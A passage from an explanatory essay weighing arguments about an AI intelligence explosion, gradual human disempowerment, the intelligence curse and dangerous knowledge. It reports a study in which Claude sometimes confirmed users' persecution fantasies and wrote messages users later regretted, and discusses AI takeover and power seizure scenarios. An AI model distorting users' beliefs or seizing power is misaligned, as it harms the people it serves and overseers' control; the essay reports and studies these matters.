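Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ to 0.75, so 100 times as much effort in one year gives only about 30 times as much progress. They set $\beta$ to 2.4, which means each advance makes the next considerably harder. With research effort growing at 4% a year, technology improves at a steady 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

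A century at that rate raises the economy's productivity about 3.5-fold. To fit that growth into ten years, technology has to improve ten times as fast throughout. Research effort first has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year, for a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress. Because this margin is so large, MacAskill and Moorhouse remain confident even though nearly every number in the calculation is uncertain.

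The margin also depends on an assumption that isn't very conservative. In the conservative scenario, training compute stops growing but algorithms still improve 2.5x a year, faster than in the scenario where it keeps growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing power. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms stopped improving, and only inference compute continued to double every year, research effort would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade. That is still more than 620, but it would leave little margin for other obstacles.

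### What would not speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that in an intelligence explosion, technology would speed up while people still needed the same time to think, learn and reach agreements. If everything in history had happened ten times faster, including people's thoughts, it would have turned out the same. They compare this mismatch to living through the century from 1925 to 2025 with the same technological change, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

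They also imagine the events of that century at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

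Institutions also impose minimum delays that faster research would not shorten. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

The missile crisis illustrates the problem, but it isn't evidence that future crises will run on that schedule. Two human leaders might still take thirteen days over a dispute if nothing forced them to go faster. The analogy fits best when machines or rivals set the pace, for example when a drone attack could succeed within minutes or a country expects its rival to have an unbeatable missile defence by next spring.

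Research would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or slow, as in drug development. This unevenness could itself be dangerous. If AI systems can design a pathogen largely by simulation while a vaccine still has to go through human trials, the threat may arrive well before the defence, although building the pathogen would take laboratory work too. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people will make worse decisions in a hurry and without preparation, but they don't claim that faster progress is worse overall.

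### Experiments and equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress. A drug company with a million AI chemists, for example, would still have to wait while patients take the drug. To allow for such delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse increase their requirement from 1,000 times as much research effort over the decade to 10,000 times.

One of their models supports that allowance. It treats research as a mixture of thinking and physical inputs, weighted 70% and 30% because labour makes up around 70% of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, their formulas imply that thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. The conservative scenario provides far more than that. But this kind of model assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. If every experiment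 needs its own telescope time or patients, extra thinkers add nothing once the facilities are full.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers first finish the work that can be done in parallel, then mostly wait for experiments that must run one after another. The rate of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-millionfold increase in effort gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal rate. They concede that under this model the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also become harder to find. The case looks slightly worse when timing is included, because if research effort grows fivefold each year, the rate reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, and the ten years yield about 70 years of progress.

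Forethought gives several reasons to expect a century of progress anyway. One is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in particle physics. This argument is limited because, as Forethought acknowledges in another footnote, a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, has become enormously more productive and now makes up less than 1% of US output. A stronger argument is that experiments could be better planned. If thinking is abundant and telescope time is scarce, it makes sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on planning each observation, although nobody knows how much that would gain.

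In the longer run, robots could build the missing equipment. Suppose a $100,000 robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year, works five times as many hours and costs $25,000 a year to run. It nets $225,000 a year and pays for itself in less than six months, so its owner could soon buy two more. That requires a robot as good as the worker, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Physical limits would therefore probably matter most in the early years, when people had the least experience of the new pace.

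### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and the pace of adoption depends on how fast firms and institutions can change. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around the motors.

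Survey evidence from 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with this. Nine out of ten of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes fast AI progress seriously, also expects slow adoption. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the delay between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread in a similar way, but capable AI could do the IT work of helping companies install it. Regulation is his main reason to expect a longer delay.

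Alexander nevertheless gives even odds that AI will go from doing most knowledge jobs to surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields within four years. In most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI therefore arrives before ordinary firms have finished adopting human-level AI. The adoption objection is a good reason to doubt that hospitals, farms and building sites would experience a century of change in ten years. It applies less to a software loop inside a few AI companies, which can use AI in their own research without outside customers, or to a weapon that one government wants. Slow adoption can make matters worse if the institutions that adopt AI last are the ones that have to regulate it.

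Alexander also doubts that a century of technology could be invented in a single year. He argues that people usually have to use and tinker with one generation of technology before they can see how to build the next, so if each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a hundred of them into one year. The argument is weaker against a century of technology in a decade. But he notes that people discovered more in 2025–2026 than in the whole century after 4100 BC, so the pace of invention can clearly increase by a huge factor.

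### Evidence from 2026

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse cited METR's finding that the length of machine learning tasks that AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. If this continued, AI would become able between 2028 and 2031 to automate many tasks that take human experts up to a month.

Progress since then has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. Reaching tasks that take a working month would require between three and four more doublings, or about ten months at the recent pace and two years at the old one. METR also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks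 can't yet replace a researcher who has to choose what to work on.

Reports from inside the AI industry also show rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short code snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures on the effect of such tools. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly 4x. Another report found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure how productive people feel or how much code they produce, and either can rise several-fold while research speeds up much less.

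Cunningham and colleagues try to work out what such gains imply for the software loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. Their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

As in the toy model near the start, the return to research, $r$, measures how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much more effective research becomes when AI is more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

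Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they set $r$ to 1. Past data suggest a value of 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double the effectiveness of research, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Based on the gains that engineers report, they estimate about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as effective, and the loop would die out without more people or chips.

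They add that the 9% seems to be rising, and that the answer depends heavily on the other numbers. They take the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from one study, but they also list an estimate of 10x a year for all sources of algorithmic progress together. With that figure and the others unchanged, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which AI has already passed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

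An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI systems might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without becoming much better at running a hospital. Some of the gains are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the common view that AI contributes to frontier research but so far makes only the easy discoveries. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps its owner pick apples. If the robot can't reach the high branches, a million robots will clear the low ones very quickly and then achieve little. The 25x estimate can describe real research only if AI first becomes able to make the harder discoveries.

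The speed of AI progress alone would not show whether a loop has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. The fast progress of 2026 could therefore have happened with or without a software loop. To tell which, outsiders would need data that companies mostly keep private, such as how much of their research budget goes to running AI systems that do research.

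### What survives slower progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 50x scenario depends on the software loop, but their argument does not. In the scenario without the loop, AI research effort still grows by 12.5x a year, because companies keep adding chips and improving algorithms in the ordinary way. In their main model, even 5x a year after parity is more than enough for a century of progress in a decade. Much bigger threats to that outcome are that AI never reaches parity or that experiments have to happen one after another, and their calculation does little to rule out either.

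Even if a decade brought only thirty years of progress, governments would face three decades' worth of new weapons and legal questions within two or three electoral terms. They would have more time to learn from mistakes than if progress were faster, so settling distant questions in advance, such as who may claim other star systems, would be much less urgent. The case for defences against engineered pathogens would weaken much less, because a single release could kill a great many people at any speed of progress.

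MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at better than even, and in 2025 they thought it could quite possibly start within ten years. They compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before the fire. If a measure's benefit in an explosion would be fifty times its cost, it's worth taking at any probability above 2%. This argument works well for cheap measures such as teaching civil servants to use AI, which would be useful even if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour making society more resilient, but they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm if AI develops normally. The insurance argument is weaker for some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other proposals, such as rules that slow AI development or limit claims on space resources, because those could have large downsides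 if no explosion came.

The argument for considering the challenges together depends least on how fast AI advances. Some people want to merge all work on advanced AI into a single project, so that developers no longer race one another and cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this would also give whoever ran the project a great deal of power. Granting AI systems some rights might give them less reason to seize power, but it could also rule out some methods for aligning them. Someone who studied only AI takeover could recommend the single project without noticing that it could make a coup more likely, and that would be a mistake whether the technology took ten years to arrive or fifty.

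## Why the world could go badly even with aligned AI

Forethought's case starts from the speed of technological change. Other writers argue that people could lose control of their future even if change were much slower and every AI system did what its users asked. Institutions that no longer needed people's work might stop serving them. AI might help somebody discover a weapon that nobody can defend against. Companies racing each other might not use a good alignment method, or might use it to gain power over everyone else.

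### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies and governments serve ordinary people fairly well. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and clerks, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters even more than voting, though people rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it.

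AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would end the dependence. This could happen as companies and officials handed over one job after another, even if every AI system faithfully carried out its instructions. It wouldn't require any AI system to seek power or anyone to plan a coup.

The change could begin in the economy. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy what they want because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI does the work instead, less money reaches them and companies have less reason to produce what they want. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, and so would regulation, since rules on minimum wages and safety don't apply to software. Students who expect AI to do a job also have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers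 with fewer people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer through shares or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities. For example, data centres might outbid farms for land and electricity, making food expensive even in a booming economy.

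Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a belief in circulation even after those communities were gone. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers reported them, so accounts of Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were later enough to get a Meta model to imitate it. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so this is only weak evidence that AI systems could sustain a culture without people.

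Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues argue that public schooling and political rights spread partly because governments needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. AI companies could replace workers as the main source of tax revenue. Automated weapons and surveillance could replace much of the army and police, and AI systems could draft and apply laws. Elections might continue, but governments would have less to lose by weakening them.

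### From a lost job to a lost vote

Suppose an insurance clerk loses her job to an AI system that handles claims faster and more fairly than she did. The AI is working as intended. Her union loses members, and a strike by those who remain wouldn't hold up any claims. The government taxes AI companies and pays her a generous income, so she is no poorer. But she used to help fund the government and now depends on it for her income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Redistribution replaces people's lost income but makes them depend on the state just as it has less reason to serve them.

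A company that supplies a tenth of the government's revenue wants to build a data centre that would use most of a town's water. The residents object. Ten years earlier they could have gone on strike, or found a sympathetic official in the planning office. Now the company can threaten to move abroad, software has replaced most of the officials, and the residents have only their votes. The company spends some of its profits on advertising and lobbying. The government approves the data centre, then relaxes the rule that made companies consult residents, which will make it harder for the next town to object.

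This story is weakest on voting, because millions of people living on the same payment would be a very large bloc, and politicians court pensioners today although most of them have stopped working. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, so the remedies are political. This holds as long as governments that lose elections leave office, and police and soldiers accept the result. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government might be tempted to change these conditions, but they don't show how often or how soon one would succeed.

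### The intelligence curse

Governments of oil-rich countries don't need their citizens' taxes, and many have served their people badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could create the same problem in every country.

They first describe large companies, where they expect AI to replace staff from the bottom up. A firm first hires fewer junior analysts, because an AI system does the same work a little better for $10,000 a year. Later it hires none, then lays off managers, and eventually some boards might replace the chief executive. An employer who likes his staff could keep them, but he would have to compete with firms that replaced theirs.

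Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their leaders' hold on power. They argue that AI would weaken both incentives. Even if parents always want human teachers, they may have no money to pay them, and the government may have no reason to fund schools for children who will never work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

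Resource-rich states have a mixed record. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that applies the same argument to tax policy, wrongly lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Its recommendation, to tax AI before governments lose their reason to do so, doesn't depend on that example.

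The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Autocrats who fear their people buy them off with public services. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) includes a formal model of this bargain, though the model isn't about AI. In it, an elite shares just enough that revolt isn't worth attempting.

For instance, suppose a successful revolt would win the people 60% of national income, and a failed one would win them nothing. If revolts have a 50% chance of success, the elite has to offer the people 30% to prevent one. If automated police cut the chance to 5%, the elite has to offer only 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of unrest is poor evidence that people are secure, since nobody revolts in either case.

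In the model, promises an elite makes under threat are not credible once the threat passes, unless institutions such as voting rights lock them in. This fits European history from 1820 to 1938, when governments tended to extend the vote as signs of revolution increased. The model also supports settling people's rights to AI wealth while their work still gives them leverage.

Norway suggests that this can succeed. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. One study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Rich democracies would have the same advantage when AI arrives. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs people to staff its army and offices. No country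 has yet tested what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens for revenue, soldiers or office staff.

### Rising wages, falling influence

Workers might do well for some time before any of this happened. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If that share fell from 60% to 50%, wages would still rise if output per worker grew by more than 20%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it covers, labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it would probably raise pay.

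That is good evidence against treating every fall in labour's share as a loss for workers, but it is weaker evidence about full automation. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. A decade of rising pay would fit their fears as well as it fits optimism, and voters might then see little reason to act.

Workers could protect themselves by owning part of the capital that replaces them. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns of risks to democracy if workers own little of it. It is less certain how long this protection would last. Drago and Laine expect those who hold capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage, because money could then buy any amount of talent. Kulveit and colleagues cite the counterargument that England's landowners were rich when the Industrial Revolution began and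 still lost power to entrepreneurs. Workers who own only a few shares may not do any better.

### Would aligned assistants protect their users?

The best reply to these arguments is that people would have aligned AI to help them. An assistant acting in its user's interests could warn her that the consultation rule was about to disappear, explain the bill, find other voters who objected and help them bargain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people faithfully, and Drago and Laine want AI that serves individual users.

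Such assistants would help most where people lose influence through ignorance or lack of time, for example if laws became too complicated for anyone to read. They would help less where everyone already understands the problem but anyone who acted alone would lose out.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a problem of the second kind. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. One firm can save $30,000 by automating a job, but the worker's lost spending will cost the ten firms $40,000 in total. The firm that automates loses only $4,000 of that, so it gains $26,000, although the firms together lose $10,000. If every firm automates a job, they all end up worse off. An honest AI adviser would still tell each firm to automate, because automating is in that firm's own interest.

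The trap arises only if the firms' owners spend less of the savings in the same sector than the workers would have. Giving workers a share of profits would narrow the gap, since they would spend some of the money in the sector. But a deal between one firm and its staff can't recover the sales that its rivals lose. Recovering those sales takes a tax or an agreement across the whole sector. AI could help negotiate an agreement, but the firms that opposed it would also have capable AI assistants, and probably more of them than its supporters had.

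*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence on whether present assistants serve their users well. It studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that kept them private, for signs that the AI might leave users with false beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask AI to write to the council, and the letter might not express her real view.

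Severe risks of this kind were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' persecution fantasies or, over 50 to 100 exchanges, wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending these messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Two other findings are more worrying for the idea of AI delegates. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training on immediate approval could encourage the problem. Moderate or severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations users chose to rate, and Sharma and colleagues don't know its cause.

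The study measures a different kind of disempowerment from the one in the insurance clerk's story. Her AI assistant could give her accurate information and write the letter she wanted, and the government could still ignore it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two kinds could combine in the workplace. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working without AI, and the AI gradually shapes the team's judgments, important work could drift away from what anyone wants even before AI replaces the people entirely.

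### Resistance and recovery

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and resist, often before a threat arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of mass unemployment could cause strikes, new parties or violent conflict while most people still had jobs. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come partly from such reactions, as well as from the technology itself.

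Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that the pressures reinforce one another, because companies that gain from automation can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This would make resistance harder, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. People have the most leverage early, when employers and armies still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if the first job losses are sudden and visible, and weaker if wages rise for ten years first.

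For the outcome to be as bad as extinction or close to it, the loss also has to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Relying on AI for hospitals or tax collection doesn't meet that standard while voters can still change how the systems work. The case for permanence is the least developed part of the argument. It relies mainly on automated police and armies, which would remove the last resort people have had against bad governments.

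Ordinary safety testing would do little to prevent a gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes as a danger with no single responsible agent and no single defining event. A company could test each of its models and correctly find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They also propose human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to work only as stopgaps, because countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of control.

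### Dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen's essay *ASI existential risk* argues that people pay too much attention to whether superintelligence escapes human control. He thinks the basic danger is the power it gives to whoever uses it, because one person with very bad intentions would be enough to cause a disaster.

Nielsen starts from the fact that deep knowledge is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped people build nuclear weapons, and there was no way to get only the benefits. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows whether it's true. If it is, superintelligence could find a recipe centuries before humans otherwise would, and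 explain it to people who could never have found it themselves.

Some people would want to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. Police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out poorly. Nielsen imagines a similar group asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

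A system with intent alignment does what its user wants, so it would refuse to help the cult only if its developers added that refusal. Every other developer would have to do the same, or the cult could use another system. Nielsen doubts that they would. Armies and some open-source groups will want AI without such limits. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone making a pandemic virus.

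Nielsen thinks the best reply is that defences would keep pace, since people have usually dealt with the dangers of new technology as they appeared and would have AI to help with the next ones. He agrees that this has worked thousands of times and will probably keep working for a while, but he doubts it will work forever, because defence isn't necessarily as easy as attack.

AI could make defence harder by increasing the number of people able to attack. Suppose 1,000 people could make a terrible weapon, and each year one in 1,000 of them tries. A defence that stops 99% of attempts lets one succeed about once a century. If AI gives the same ability to a million people, and the same proportion try, that defence lets through about ten attacks a year. To get back to one a century, it would have to stop 99.999% of attempts.

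Defenders can avoid this problem if the weapon needs something scarce. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought that people could make a simple bomb at home, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because weapons-grade material is so hard to get. Controls on uranium work no matter how many people know the design. Controls on DNA synthesis could do something similar for viruses, as long as attackers still need equipment that governments can monitor. They would stop working if AI found a method that needs only ordinary supplies, or built the equipment itself.

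As another defence, one forum reader suggested aligning AI with the principle that it shouldn't develop technology faster than institutions can manage. There is a partial precedent in biology, where researchers who had worked toward mirror bacteria, organisms made from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise, publicly gave up the work before anyone had made one. A superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers at least as well as they did. But the principle protects people only if the most capable systems all follow it, which again requires their developers to agree.

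### Whether alignment work makes things worse

Nielsen also argues that much alignment research does harm. An AI system that follows instructions is easier to sell than one that insults or ignores customers. Researchers who make AI behave better therefore bring in money and speed up its development, while poorly funded work on preventing the spread of dangerous technology falls further behind.

This criticism applies much more to some alignment research than to the rest. Methods that teach a chatbot to be polite and useful help sell it immediately. A method for detecting hidden goals in a system more capable than its overseers has little value to customers today, though a company might one day need it before releasing a superintelligence. One reader accepted Nielsen's point about the methods in current commercial models but thought more careful alignment work could still be worth doing.

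Alignment research may be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI. Suppose an advance reduces the risk of AI takeover by two percentage points but brings superintelligence forward by six months. If each extra year of preparation would reduce other catastrophic risks by one point, losing six months adds half a point of risk, and the research is clearly worthwhile. If a year would reduce those risks by five points, the loss adds 2.5 points, and the research does net harm. Nielsen gives good reasons to take this harm into account, but he doesn't estimate its size or the size of the benefit, so he can't show that alignment work is harmful overall.

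He also goes too far in treating control as secondary. As another reader pointed out, what people should do depends on whether they can control superintelligence. Countries could agree to develop it together under strict rules if they can control it, but otherwise the same agreement might end in disaster, and they would do better not to build it.

### The problems left after alignment

In *alignment is not all you need*, Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact supposes that engineers have solved alignment and asks what could still go wrong. He takes the problems in order, each time assuming that people have solved the one before.

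The first problem is coordination. Companies and countries that want to be first with advanced AI may not take the time to apply a solution to alignment properly, and a careful developer who slows down may lose to a careless one. No company would risk its own destruction if the danger were obvious and the solution took little time or money, but one might if the safer method delayed a product by a year and its managers had convinced themselves that their model was already safe enough.

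Even if everybody uses the solution, somebody has to control the systems. Jones thinks that whoever did would control most of the world's productive capacity, and might gain military and political dominance too. Giving everyone access to the models would include Nielsen's cult, and Jones doubts that it would make power equal, because those with the most computing power could run the most copies.

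The last problem is economic. Most people may have nothing to sell, even if the winners don't try to dominate anyone. Jones thinks proposals for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, usually ignore why a government would keep paying people who offer it nothing in return, which is the intelligence curse again. He thinks they also usually ignore what happens abroad. A tax on American AI companies could support an unemployed clerk in Ohio, but Congress seems unlikely to send the same payment to one in Manila.

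One reader objected that people don't need economic power to live well, and that societies could instead work out how to settle conflicting interests fairly and stop anyone from seizing control of the AI systems. This is partly right, since children and pensioners can live well without earning anything. But people without economic leverage would have only politics to protect them, so they would depend on every future government behaving well.

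Solving these problems one at a time may not work, because the solutions interfere with one another. Keeping dangerous AI in a few hands makes Nielsen's disaster less likely but domination by those few more likely, and spreading it widely does the reverse. To deal with this, Drago and Laine would first build defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of catastrophe is the main argument for centralising control. They would then spread AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. That order seems sensible, but it requires the defences to be ready before companies automate most work. Jones doesn't expect AI itself to make these problems easy to solve, because it may already be able to cause them by the time it can solve them.

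## Which problems can be left to aligned superintelligence

The two sides disagree most about whether AI will make the remaining problems easy. Jones doubts that it will. On the all-or-nothing view, an aligned superintelligence would solve these problems far better than people could, so work on them today is mostly wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this reasoning is right for only some problems.

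### Why later work could swamp today's

In their drug-discovery example, searching by hand still helps patients who need a drug before the AI arrives, but it adds almost nothing to what medicine can do afterwards.

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies the same argument to research on AI strategy, meaning how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. There are more open questions than researchers have time for. At some point AI will add so much research capacity that an extra hour of research today could turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems. For example, ten thousand AI researchers running at ten times human speed would do in under three hours what ten people do in three years.

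The essay still recommends working on the early part of the transition, even when later questions seem more important, because early answers can affect decisions that people will have to make before AI help arrives. Research that makes this help come sooner or work better also remains valuable.

The argument also depends on how likely the help is to come in time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AIs will answer a question before anyone needs the answer, and that in those cases today's work on it is worth a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Today's work still keeps about 20% of its value, because help may come late or not at all. The 80% reduction is a good reason to prefer other questions, but ignoring this one completely makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that trustworthy help will arrive first.

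Forethought defers some of its own work. Its *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* says the organisation is very interested in automating macrostrategy, research into the largest questions about humanity's future. Meanwhile, its staff are working on space governance and on how to evaluate the character of AI systems, two subjects on which it thinks early decisions could last.

### Problems that arrive before the help

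Some problems will probably arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can competently advise a government on how to respond. People could also use AI well below superintelligence to seize power in a country, and if they controlled a later superintelligence, it couldn't restore the balance of power.

How much this matters depends on how long the gap is and whether people can repair the damage. If AI can mislead voters in March and give sound advice on the problem in May, a government may lose little by waiting. If the gap is five years, people will have time to respond in ordinary ways, as they have to other new media. The case for early work is much stronger when the harm can't be undone, as with an engineered pandemic, because it could happen during even a short gap.

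Another option is to delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement missions beyond the Solar System for now. That would leave the hard question of who gets what to people with much better advice. But somebody would still have to negotiate the agreement before the first launch.

### Treaties, training and appointments

People have to start working on other problems well before they arise. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still need time to negotiate it and persuade their legislatures. Countries are also already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those precedents could affect how many armed drones they build later.

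Human learning wouldn't speed up much either, so even with a good AI tutor, a minister who first heard of an intelligence explosion after it began would have to make huge decisions while still learning the basics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse especially emphasize who holds office. Political leaders usually serve terms of several years, company chiefs often stay about as long, and replacing either can take months. If an intelligence explosion began in the spring of 2029 and lasted a year, the US president elected in November 2028 would hold office throughout, so voters would have made one of their most important decisions about superintelligence before it existed.

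Institutions can move faster in an emergency, as many governments did in early 2020 when they passed major laws within weeks. But they relied on existing agencies and on officials already in their jobs. The time-lag argument is therefore more convincing for choosing and training people than for writing detailed rules, which an AI adviser could later improve and a legislature could pass quickly in a crisis.

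### A bargain before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the US and China racing to build superintelligence. Before the race ends, the two countries could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits.

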